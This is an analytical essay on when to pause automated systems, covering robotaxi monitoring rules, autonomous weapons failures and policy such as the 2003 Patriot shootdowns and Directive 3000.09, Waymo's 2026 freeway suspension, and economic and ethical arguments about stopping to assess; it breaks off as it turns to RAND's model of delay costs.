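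The requirement looks like weak protection against sudden crashes. Waymo designs its cars to drive without a supervisor, so the monitor might wait months for a mistake that needed correcting. Bainbridge expected people to do worst in that situation. The reported terms don't mention short shifts, gaze monitoring or practice.

A monitor would be much more useful after a car had stopped. Someone in the driver's seat could move it out of an ambulance's way or drive it through a dark junction without waiting for remote staff. After the Cruise collision, a person aboard might have realised that a woman was under the car, although the car began moving again almost immediately. These tasks require someone who is awake and can drive, which is much easier than staying vigilant for hours without a break.

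The requirement would create jobs only if companies still chose to operate. A car running 20 hours a day needs 140 hours of monitoring a week, or three and a half full-time workers. The car would need seven if two monitors rode together and switched every half-hour. Those labor costs might lead a company to stay out of the city. The city would then gain no monitoring jobs, though its existing rideshare drivers would face less competition.

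Protecting those drivers was an explicit aim of the ordinance. Council member Robin Wonsley, who voted for it, said its basis was also "how do we protect workers". Before the override vote, she said that if it failed she would bring a separate resolution on rideshare jobs. A separate resolution would let the council debate drivers' livelihoods without also deciding whether a person in the front seat makes a robotaxi safer.

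## Autonomous weapons and military drones

An air defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether the object on its screen is an incoming missile. Armed forces therefore let machines make much of this decision long before driverless taxis existed. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not in large numbers.

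### Why war makes failure harder to rule out

Road users rarely try to fool a driverless car, but an enemy will jam a drone's radio, put out decoys and look for whatever confuses its software. The statistics that engineers use for cars are therefore less reliable for weapons. Suppose a weapon identifies its targets correctly in all of 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3 percent, provided that wartime conditions resemble those of the trials. If the enemy then discovers that the weapon attacks civilian lorries fitted with a certain metal frame, the error rate for those lorries could be close to 100 percent, and the enemy can choose how many lorries to fit with it.

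Realistic trials are also scarce. Interceptor missiles can cost millions of dollars each, and 60 firings without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 5 percent on the failure rate. A test range can't easily reproduce a sky full of friendly aircraft or a tired crew that expects to be attacked. An attacker could also add a fault after testing ended. The Pentagon's 2012 policy listed enemy cyber attacks as a cause of failure, along with human error and coding errors.

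Armed forces have good reason to keep failures secret, because an enemy could exploit them. But secrecy also keeps allies, other manufacturers and outside researchers from learning about them. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are unusual because two official reviews published their main findings.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software classifies each object by features such as speed and flight path. The crew can require a person to authorise each launch, or choose an automatic mode in which the software fires unless somebody stops it.

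On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, which published a summary in 2004, found weaknesses in every protection that should have saved the Tornado.

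| Protection | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might use, and the descending Tornado met them. |
| Electronic identification | The battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode, and the Tornado's own equipment had probably failed. |
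| Information from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. |
| The crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, not to recognise false alarms. |

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

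The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the F/A-18 case in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution, which added a human step before firing. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The software was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. In Scharre's account, the commander had meant only to prepare, and the people readying the launchers did not realise that this was the last human step before firing.

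In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot's performance. The system had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, less than half a percent of the warnings would have been wrong. To judge how far to trust a warning, a crew therefore needs to know how common missiles are relative to friendly aircraft, as well as how accurate the software is.

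The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, fixing electronic identification and connecting batteries to better information about the airspace. It noted that identification had already performed poorly in exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Pentagon therefore had some warning that such shootdowns could happen, even if no one expected these particular aircraft to be hit.

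### Drone boats off California

More recent failures have become public mainly through journalists. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and that another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued. Reuters's source attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

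The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, a weapons company, had shut down during a Navy exercise that May. The shutdown was a safety response, but it left the boats drifting in the way of other vessels until crews towed them off, much as a robotaxi that stops for safety can block traffic. In battle, drifting boats would also be easy targets.

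Anduril has defended its failures as a normal part of development, but the accidents show how much can go wrong at sea even when no enemy interferes. The paused contract shows that an armed force can stop one supplier's work without ending its whole drone programme.

### When automated forces react to each other

A weapon can pass every test alone and still behave dangerously against another automated force. Suppose that two forces' defences each answer incoming fire automatically. Force A fires a shots for every shot it detects, and Force B fires b. After one complete exchange, the amount of fire has been multiplied by:

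a × b

The shooting dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If a is 0.9, so that A always fires back slightly less than it received, and b is 1.3, the product is 1.17. If an exchange takes four seconds and commanders need a minute to understand what is happening, 15 exchanges pass before anyone intervenes. By then the shooting has grown more than tenfold, and a single false alarm may have started it.

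A's engineers could test their own software thoroughly and correctly conclude that it calms a fight down. They would still be wrong about the outcome because they don't know b, which the enemy keeps secret and can change overnight.

The model is crude, since real forces run out of ammunition and don't react in fixed proportions. But automated stock trading has produced something similar. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. According to the regulators' report, an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Two opposing armies have no shared safeguard that can pause both at once, but each can limit how much its own weapons fire before a person has to approve more. Such a limit slows the escalation whatever the enemy's software does,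 though it could leave troops exposed during a real mass attack.

### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member countries to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. The reviews also depend on test results, because lawyers can't judge whether a weapon will distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other.

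The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It doesn't ban these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that operators need controls they can readily understand and training in a system's limitations under realistic conditions.

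The directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, testers have to evaluate it again. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under a law reproduced by ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

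It is hard to know how well the senior review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review when officials were considering the 2023 revision, about a decade after the policy began. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful attempts to find out how the Pentagon was carrying out reviews under the new version.

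The directive also exempts some systems from senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden missile attacks. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield would seem to qualify, although the best-documented failures of automated fire came from Patriots. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too. If software proposes 80 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 45 seconds for each, but the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition should cover the software that chooses targets as well as the drone that strikes them.

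### The push to field weapons faster

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

Other policies have put more emphasis on speed. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to establish a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project will also develop a weapons-buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command.

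A separate memo concerns weapons that shoot down drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the memo generally gives lawyers 10 days to finish their reviews once they have the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The published summaries don't mention a similar duty for officials who approve one, which makes approval the easier choice for an official who is unsure.

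Reusing good test results saves time, and the memo tells commanders to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon. But whoever decides that nothing material has changed may be wrong. A counter-drone weapon that worked at a remote desert base could face far more friendly aircraft near a city, and the Patriot figures show how much the number of friendly aircraft matters.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials from six projects had identified risks in operational use, which is partly reassuring because assessments are meant to find risks, but officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The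 Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

### A ban, limits or national review

Governments disagree about whether national checks like these are enough. Some want a treaty banning weapons that can kill without a person giving the final order. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The United States, Russia and Israel have opposed committing to negotiate binding rules, so each country remains mainly responsible for reviewing its own weapons.

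A ban on unpredictable weapons would address unforeseen failure most directly, but it would need a test of predictability, because every complicated weapon has some undiscovered faults. A ban on targeting people is easier to define, but it would not have saved the aircrews in 2003, because the Patriot's software had misclassified their aircraft as missiles. Any rule about human control would also be hard to verify. A Patriot crew could change modes on a console, and an inspector who examined the launcher afterwards could not tell which mode they had used.

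Countries debated these positions in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries supported legally binding rules.

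The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The talks did not pause the development or use of any weapon. 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"* cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had earlier removed from the draft a provision on human verification of targets.

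The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than 10 years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because governments have now agreed to draft something but kept the option of making it voluntary. Some observers want countries to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated that way in the 1990s and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

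### Does the side that pauses lose?

The usual objection to stopping is that an enemy won't stop too. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack without that link is harder to defeat. A country that spends a year on further tests might lose soldiers or territory that such drones would have protected.

A faulty weapon also endangers the country that owns it. After the presidential order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update of the directive could pose to American troops and allies. According to his office, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with American autonomous weapons so that host countries would withdraw permission for bases or flights. If so, the United States could lose the use of an airfield because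 of an accident with an unreliable weapon, even if no Americans were killed.

A simple model shows when each argument succeeds. Two rival countries can each field a weapon now or test it for another year. Let g be what a country gains, and its rival loses, if it alone fields the weapon now. Let c be the damage a country should expect from its own weapon's faults if it skips the tests. The entries show the result for the first country.

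| First country's choice | Rival tests | Rival fields now |
|---|---|---|
| Field now | g − c | −c |
| Test | 0 | −g |

If g is larger than c, fielding now is better whatever the rival does. Both countries then field faulty weapons and lose c, although both would have been better off if both had tested. The objection is correct in this case, and the countries need an agreement they can verify. If c is larger than g, testing is better whatever the rival does, and a country should pause even if its rival does not.

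Governments are likely to underestimate c, because it consists largely of faults that nobody has found and faults that other forces have found but keep secret. They can see g more easily when a rival displays its new drones. In a desperate war g may still be larger, since a country about to lose a city might sensibly accept a weapon that sometimes fails.

The two quantities can also differ between functions of the same weapon. Withdrawing every Patriot in March 2003 would have exposed troops to the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing. But anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, and Iraq's air force did not fly in that war. Commanders could have stopped crews from firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles during an investigation, with very little loss of protection. If they had done so before 23 March, the crew would not have fired on the Tornado.

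## The argument for stopping to assess

Regulators can also stop one function of a driverless car while the rest keeps working. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo went further and suspended freeway rides in all five regions where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

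### Pauses, bans, recalls and restrictions

California's order was a pause, although headlines called it a ban, which is a much stronger measure and needs a stronger justification. A pause is a temporary stop or restriction meant to find out or correct something. It has a return condition, which is what the company must show before it may resume. The table compares a pause with the alternatives, using Waymo's year as described in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

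| Measure | What happens to the vehicles | What ends it | Waymo in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Some or all stop operating, or the fleet stops growing | The company meets the return condition | In May, Waymo stopped freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones |
| Ban | They stop for good | Only a change in the law | None |
| Software recall | They receive an update, often while still in service | The company finishes the update | In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over closed ramps and construction zones |
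| Restriction of conditions | They operate in fewer places, at lower speeds or in better weather | A return condition, or nothing if the restriction is permanent | In November, the DMV closed California's freeways to Waymo's driverless cars |

These measures can overlap. California's order restricts where the cars may drive, and it is also a pause because it lasts only until Waymo shows that its corrections work. A pause would become a ban if nobody could meet the condition for ending it, such as proving that a car will never hit anyone.

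The argument for a pause has five premises:

1. Serious failures remain unknown when a company deploys a system.
2. Growth multiplies the harm from those failures or makes it hard to reverse.
3. A stop yields knowledge at less harm than continuing.
4. That knowledge leads to a correction that works.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of stopping.

The argument needs all five, so somebody who opposes a particular pause has to refute only one.

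### Unknown failures at launch

It is hard to deny that companies deploy systems with undiscovered faults, because testing misses many rare situations.

But this is true of every new technology. Thierer and Hagemann (2014), in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*, defend "permissionless innovation", in which companies may generally try new things without asking first. They argue that if governments base policy on hypothetical worst cases, the best cases will never happen. They recommend that regulators be patient, and they expect courts to deal with harms by adapting compensation law.

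Unknown faults can't justify a stop by themselves. If they could, nobody could launch anything, and a company that finished one pause would have to begin another, because no investigation finds every fault. The case for a pause is much stronger after an accident or a near miss, which shows that the danger is real. By November 2026, Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into places where people were working.

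Lawsuits can't fully replace stopping to assess a system. They compensate people only after an injury, and only if the victim can identify who caused it. A patient whose ambulance arrived four minutes late may never learn that a stalled robotaxi was in the way. The prospect of paying damages still gives companies a reason to be careful, so regulators could use pauses alongside lawsuits.

### What growth makes worse

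Suppose a fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, and a company needs ten weeks to recognise and correct it. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a week will have about one such crash in that time, and one that drives 4 million will have about four. The larger fleet reveals the fault sooner, but it also hurts more people if the company reacts slowly.

Growth can also make a technology harder to change. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge called this problem the dilemma of control. He argued, in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control has become "costly and slow". A city can easily send 50 robotaxis back to the depot. Withdrawing 5,000 would be harder, because some residents may have sold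 their cars and the city may have cut bus routes that seemed unnecessary.

*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a precedent from ordinary cars. In the 1920s, American cities reorganised their streets for cars and taught pedestrians to keep out of the way. Passenger railways later declined, suburbs spread, and cities are still trying to become less dependent on cars.

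However, Collingridge may have been too pessimistic. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that rich democracies have often controlled risks successfully even when they acted late. They cleaned up car exhaust, for example, only after millions of polluting cars were on the road. Civil aviation became very safe even though nobody could fully analyse its risks in advance, partly because a limited number of competent operators use standardised designs with several layers of protection. Robotaxis share some of these advantages. A few companies control them, and a software update can reach a whole fleet without replacing any parts.

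A faulty braking rule is easier to correct than a city's dependence on robotaxis, but a software update does nothing for people the cars have already injured. The UCLA article also notes that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread out. Support for continuing can therefore build faster than support for stopping. Collingridge recommended keeping other options open, which here could mean maintaining enough buses and taxis for a city to manage without its robotaxis for a month.

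### Why waiting can have a value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher expressed part of this reasoning mathematically in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They studied choices that people can't undo, such as developing a wilderness. The OECD's guide *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with the example of whether to clear a forest for farming.

Suppose, with simpler numbers than the guide uses, that the farmland would be worth 100. The standing forest is worth either 200 or 20, with equal chances, and a year of study will show which. If the government has to choose today, it compares 100 for the farmland with an average of 110 for the forest, and keeps the forest. If it waits for the study, it keeps the forest when that is worth 200 and clears it when it is worth only 20. It then gets 200 half the time and 100 half the time:

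0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

Waiting is worth 40 more than the better of the two immediate choices. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. It exists because the government can use what it learns while waiting, even though it is not especially averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

Robotaxis differ from the forest because a government can later withdraw permission for them, whereas a cleared forest is lost permanently. Deaths caused by robotaxis are also permanent, but human drivers will kill some people during a pause. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Calling a harm irreversible therefore doesn't show that waiting is the cautious choice.

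The OECD adds that decision-makers gain nothing by delaying if further study can't reduce the uncertainty. It also warns that harm can continue during the delay, as it does when governments wait for better climate science before cutting emissions.

### What engineers can learn while a fleet is stopped

The hardest problem for the argument is that many failures appear only in operation. A car taken off the road, for example, will not encounter a horse on a motorway. How much investigators can learn from a stop depends on whether the failure has already happened, how often testers can recreate it and whether it requires a large fleet to occur.

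After a failure, engineers have recordings to study and can replay the event in simulation with small changes. They could do this while the fleet kept driving, but stopping the fleet prevents the same failure from hurting somebody else while they look for the cause. It can also speed up their work, because a company that loses revenue every day has a strong reason to finish. Uber and Volvo, for example, made their braking systems compatible within months of the Tempe crash.

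When testers can recreate a failure, a company can stop carrying passengers and continue testing with trained staff at the wheel, as Waymo is doing on freeways. Suppose that 50 test cars each pass 20 construction zones a day, and that the software wrongly enters a closed lane once in every 500 attempts. The testers would see about two errors a day, which would give engineers many more examples than occasional incidents with passengers would. After a correction, the same cars could pass 3,000 zones in three days. If they made no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would be 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take a month without errors.

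Supervised testing still puts people at risk. Elaine Herzberg was killed during a supervised test, and road workers may be standing just behind the cones. But 50 cars expose people to far less risk than 1,000, and supervisors are best at noticing hazards like a row of cones in plain view. Whenever a supervisor takes over, the company also needs to work out what the software would have done, because a good supervisor could otherwise make a poor correction look successful.

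**A failure that nobody has seen.** A pause does little to uncover this kind of failure. If the 50 test cars each drive 2,000 miles a week, they cover 100,000 miles a week in total and would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about every two years. Engineers might find other faults by reviewing old recordings or testing new scenarios, but they can't count on it.

*Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?* (Oxford University Press) cites Herman Herman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, on how safety can change as autonomous cars become common. Some failures depend on scale, and 50 cars won't reproduce a jam that takes 800 to form. The mock disaster drills that Koopman proposed would help if a company ran them with hundreds of empty cars, but they would be expensive and would still leave out the city's other traffic.

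Some opponents of pausing might say that society learns by trial and error, so a pause would stop that learning. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) traces this idea to the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wanted societies to change in small steps and learn from mistakes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky added that trying to prevent every risk can leave people less able to cope with surprises.

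Van de Poel accepts much of this and regards introducing any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He sets 16 conditions for such an experiment to be acceptable. Those who run it must first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning, then monitor the results, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, similarly says that an experiment has the explicit aim of learning and that people can cancel or adjust it. On this view, stopping after an error is part of learning by trial and error.

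Testers therefore learn most from a stop when a failure has already occurred, its cause is unclear and they can encounter the same situation often. Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits this description well, since test drivers can seek out roadworks. Testers would probably learn much less per week of lost service from a general pause to look for unspecified dangers.

### From knowledge to a correction

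Engineers can understand a failure and still not fix it. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and in June told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It later resumed the rides, and in November its cars entered another closed zone. One company's experience doesn't show how often corrections work, but it shows that a pause followed by a recall may not be enough.

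The underlying worry is that engineers will fix what triggered a failure but not the weakness behind it. They might teach the software that a row of orange cones means a closed lane, but the next contractor might use a lorry with a flashing arrow instead. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, believes that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). If he is right, each fix may work in only one of many contexts.

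Strict conditions for returning to service can reduce this problem. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can handle not only construction zones but also emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It could also test the cars on layouts that Waymo's engineers haven't seen, which would make it harder to pass with software fixed only for the last accident. Since an update can introduce new faults, as one apparently did in Amazon's drones at Pendleton, Waymo should also repeat tests that the old software passed.

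A correction doesn't have to repair the software. Even if Waymo's engineers never discover why the cars misread construction zones, the company could keep the cars off any freeway with scheduled roadworks, or off freeways altogether. This would prevent most of the harm, although riders would lose those trips. The premise is therefore easier to satisfy if the company accepts a smaller operational design domain.

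### Whether the harm avoided exceeds the cost

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the principle, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this rule forbids every choice, including doing nothing. A country that avoids nuclear power because of a possible meltdown, for example, may burn more coal, which also kills people. Applied to robotaxis, the rule would forbid both running them, because they might kill somebody, and pausing them, because human drivers might too.

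Sunstein thinks the rule seems useful only because people neglect some of the risks. They give extra weight to dangers that come easily to mind. The video of a Waymo car trying to get past the highway patrol spread widely, while ordinary crashes on the same freeway got little attention.

He still accepts weaker versions of the principle and wants the response to match the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify research and stronger evidence might justify disclosure or controls. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A pause is an option of this kind, so regulators have to assess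 both its benefits and its drawbacks.

Here is an invented example in arbitrary units of harm. There is a 10 percent chance that a fleet has a serious defect. A pause has a 60 percent chance of finding the defect if it exists, and engineers then have a 70 percent chance of correcting it. If the defect persists, it will cause a loss of 200. The expected value of the pause is:

0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 200 = 8.4

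The pause is worthwhile if its total harm is 5, including the trips people lose and any crashes the cars would have prevented. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change in the assumptions | Value of the pause | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | Yes |
| Corrections work only 30 percent of the time | 3.6 | No |
| The pause finds the defect only 30 percent of the time | 4.2 | No |
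| An accident raises the chance of a defect to 50 percent | 42 | Yes |
| Without a pause, engineers would correct the defect just as often, but only after half the loss | 4.2 | No |

The last row is easy to overlook, but the benefit of a pause includes only what it adds to the learning that would happen anyway. If engineers would find and fix the defect while the fleet kept running, stopping prevents only the harm that would occur before the fix. The row for an accident shows why timing matters so much, since the same pause is worth five times as much when there is good reason to suspect a defect.

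Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but an official can ask how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. With the other figures unchanged, the pause breaks even if corrections work about 42 percent of the time. An official who thinks the true figure is between 50 and 80 percent can order the pause without a more precise estimate, but one who thinks it is between 20 and 60 percent needs better evidence, because that range includes the break-even point.

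An official might also pay somewhat more than the expected value to avoid a disaster. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses $19.80 on average, so they are paying about 1 percent extra for safety. When corrections work only 30 percent of the time, the official would have to pay 39 percent extra, which is much harder to defend.

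### Bystanders who never agreed

The calculation adds up harm regardless of who agreed to bear it. Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, a cyclist in the next lane has not chosen to be involved. The Oxford University Press case study quotes the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, which wanted more evidence of safety "before involuntarily involving human beings in their testing."

Van de Poel explains why asking each participant for informed consent, the usual approach in medical research, fails for technology on public streets. Nobody can identify everyone who might cross a robotaxi's path. Even if somebody could, a single refusal would block the technology for the whole city, however large its benefits. The people asked would also lack information they needed, because some of the risks are unknown.

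He replaces individual consent with several protections. The people affected should be informed, have some influence over how the experiment runs and when it stops, and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. To keep a majority from sacrificing a minority, he adds fair sharing of risks and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm.

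Withdrawal is the difficult condition to meet, because a pedestrian can withdraw from a robotaxi experiment only by staying off the street. An elected government can withdraw on everyone's behalf by ordering a pause, which is a reason to have that power even if officials rarely use it. In California, state agencies hold the power. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that state senator Dave Cortese objected to how little control local officials have. The state's role seems to satisfy van de Poel's demand for approval by a legitimate body, but a city's residents may have very little influence over what happens on their own streets.

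Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety. She may be right about public opinion, but a majority can't consent on behalf of the person who dies, so the company would still owe that person's family an explanation and compensation.

Lack of consent doesn't automatically favour a pause. People hit by human drivers didn't agree to that risk either, and a blind passenger who depends on robotaxis may not agree to lose them. Bystanders can reasonably demand that someone accountable to them weighs these interests and can stop the cars if the balance between them changes.

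### When competitors keep driving

A company that pauses may lose customers to rivals that don't, and some of them may not come back. California's order covers only Waymo, while Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are putting self-driving vehicles on the road. According to WFTV, Koopman told The New York Times that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports, and that airport service is a large part of the value it could gain.

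Passengers who switch from Waymo to a rival may not be safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. An investigation does not establish fault, but a regulator that stops one fleet should check competing fleets for the same weakness.

Competition is a good reason not to leave the decision to companies. In the example above, a pause is worth 8.4 to society as a whole. Suppose the company would bear only a quarter of the loss of 200, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, while the people it injured bore the rest. The pause is then worth only 2.1 to the company. If it has to pay the full cost of 5, it will keep driving even though society would be better off if it stopped. Losing customers to rivals during the pause would raise the company's cost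 further.

A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by applying the same rule to every company. For instance, it could require any fleet whose cars repeatedly enter closed work zones to leave the freeways until it passes a set test. But such a rule gives companies a reason to hide failures, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its reports. The regulator therefore needs direct access to vehicle recordings, and penalties for concealment that cost companies more than a pause would.

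Each pause would be more useful if its findings were shared. Issues in Science and Technology warns that companies racing to build self-driving cars are keeping their data, and what they learn from it, to themselves. It contrasts this with the NTSB, which investigates one operator's crash so that others can avoid similar ones. If California published the cause of Waymo's construction zone failures, Zoox and Tesla could test their own cars for it without waiting for an accident.

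Rivalry between countries is a weaker objection to pausing robotaxis than to pausing weapons. An enemy's drones can attack a country that has paused its own, but a foreign company's robotaxis can't operate in San Francisco without permission. The country could still lose investment, jobs and exports. Those losses could become serious if companies moved their testing abroad, which they might do if pauses were frequent and had no clear conditions for ending. A pause of a few months in freeway driving, with a clear condition for resuming, is much less likely to drive them away. China also suspended new robotaxi licences in 2026 after a major system failure, so a country that pauses should not assume that its rivals will carry on.

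## The argument that delay costs lives

When a company stops its driverless cars, most of its passengers still travel, many of them in cars driven by people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, every month without them means some deaths and injuries that they would have prevented. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that its technology was having a "proven, positive impact" on road safety. How much harm a pause does depends on whether that is true and on how people travel while the cars are parked.

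### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), David Groves and Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written RAND's study of test mileage, tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by delaying driverless cars. They compared selling the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios in detail.

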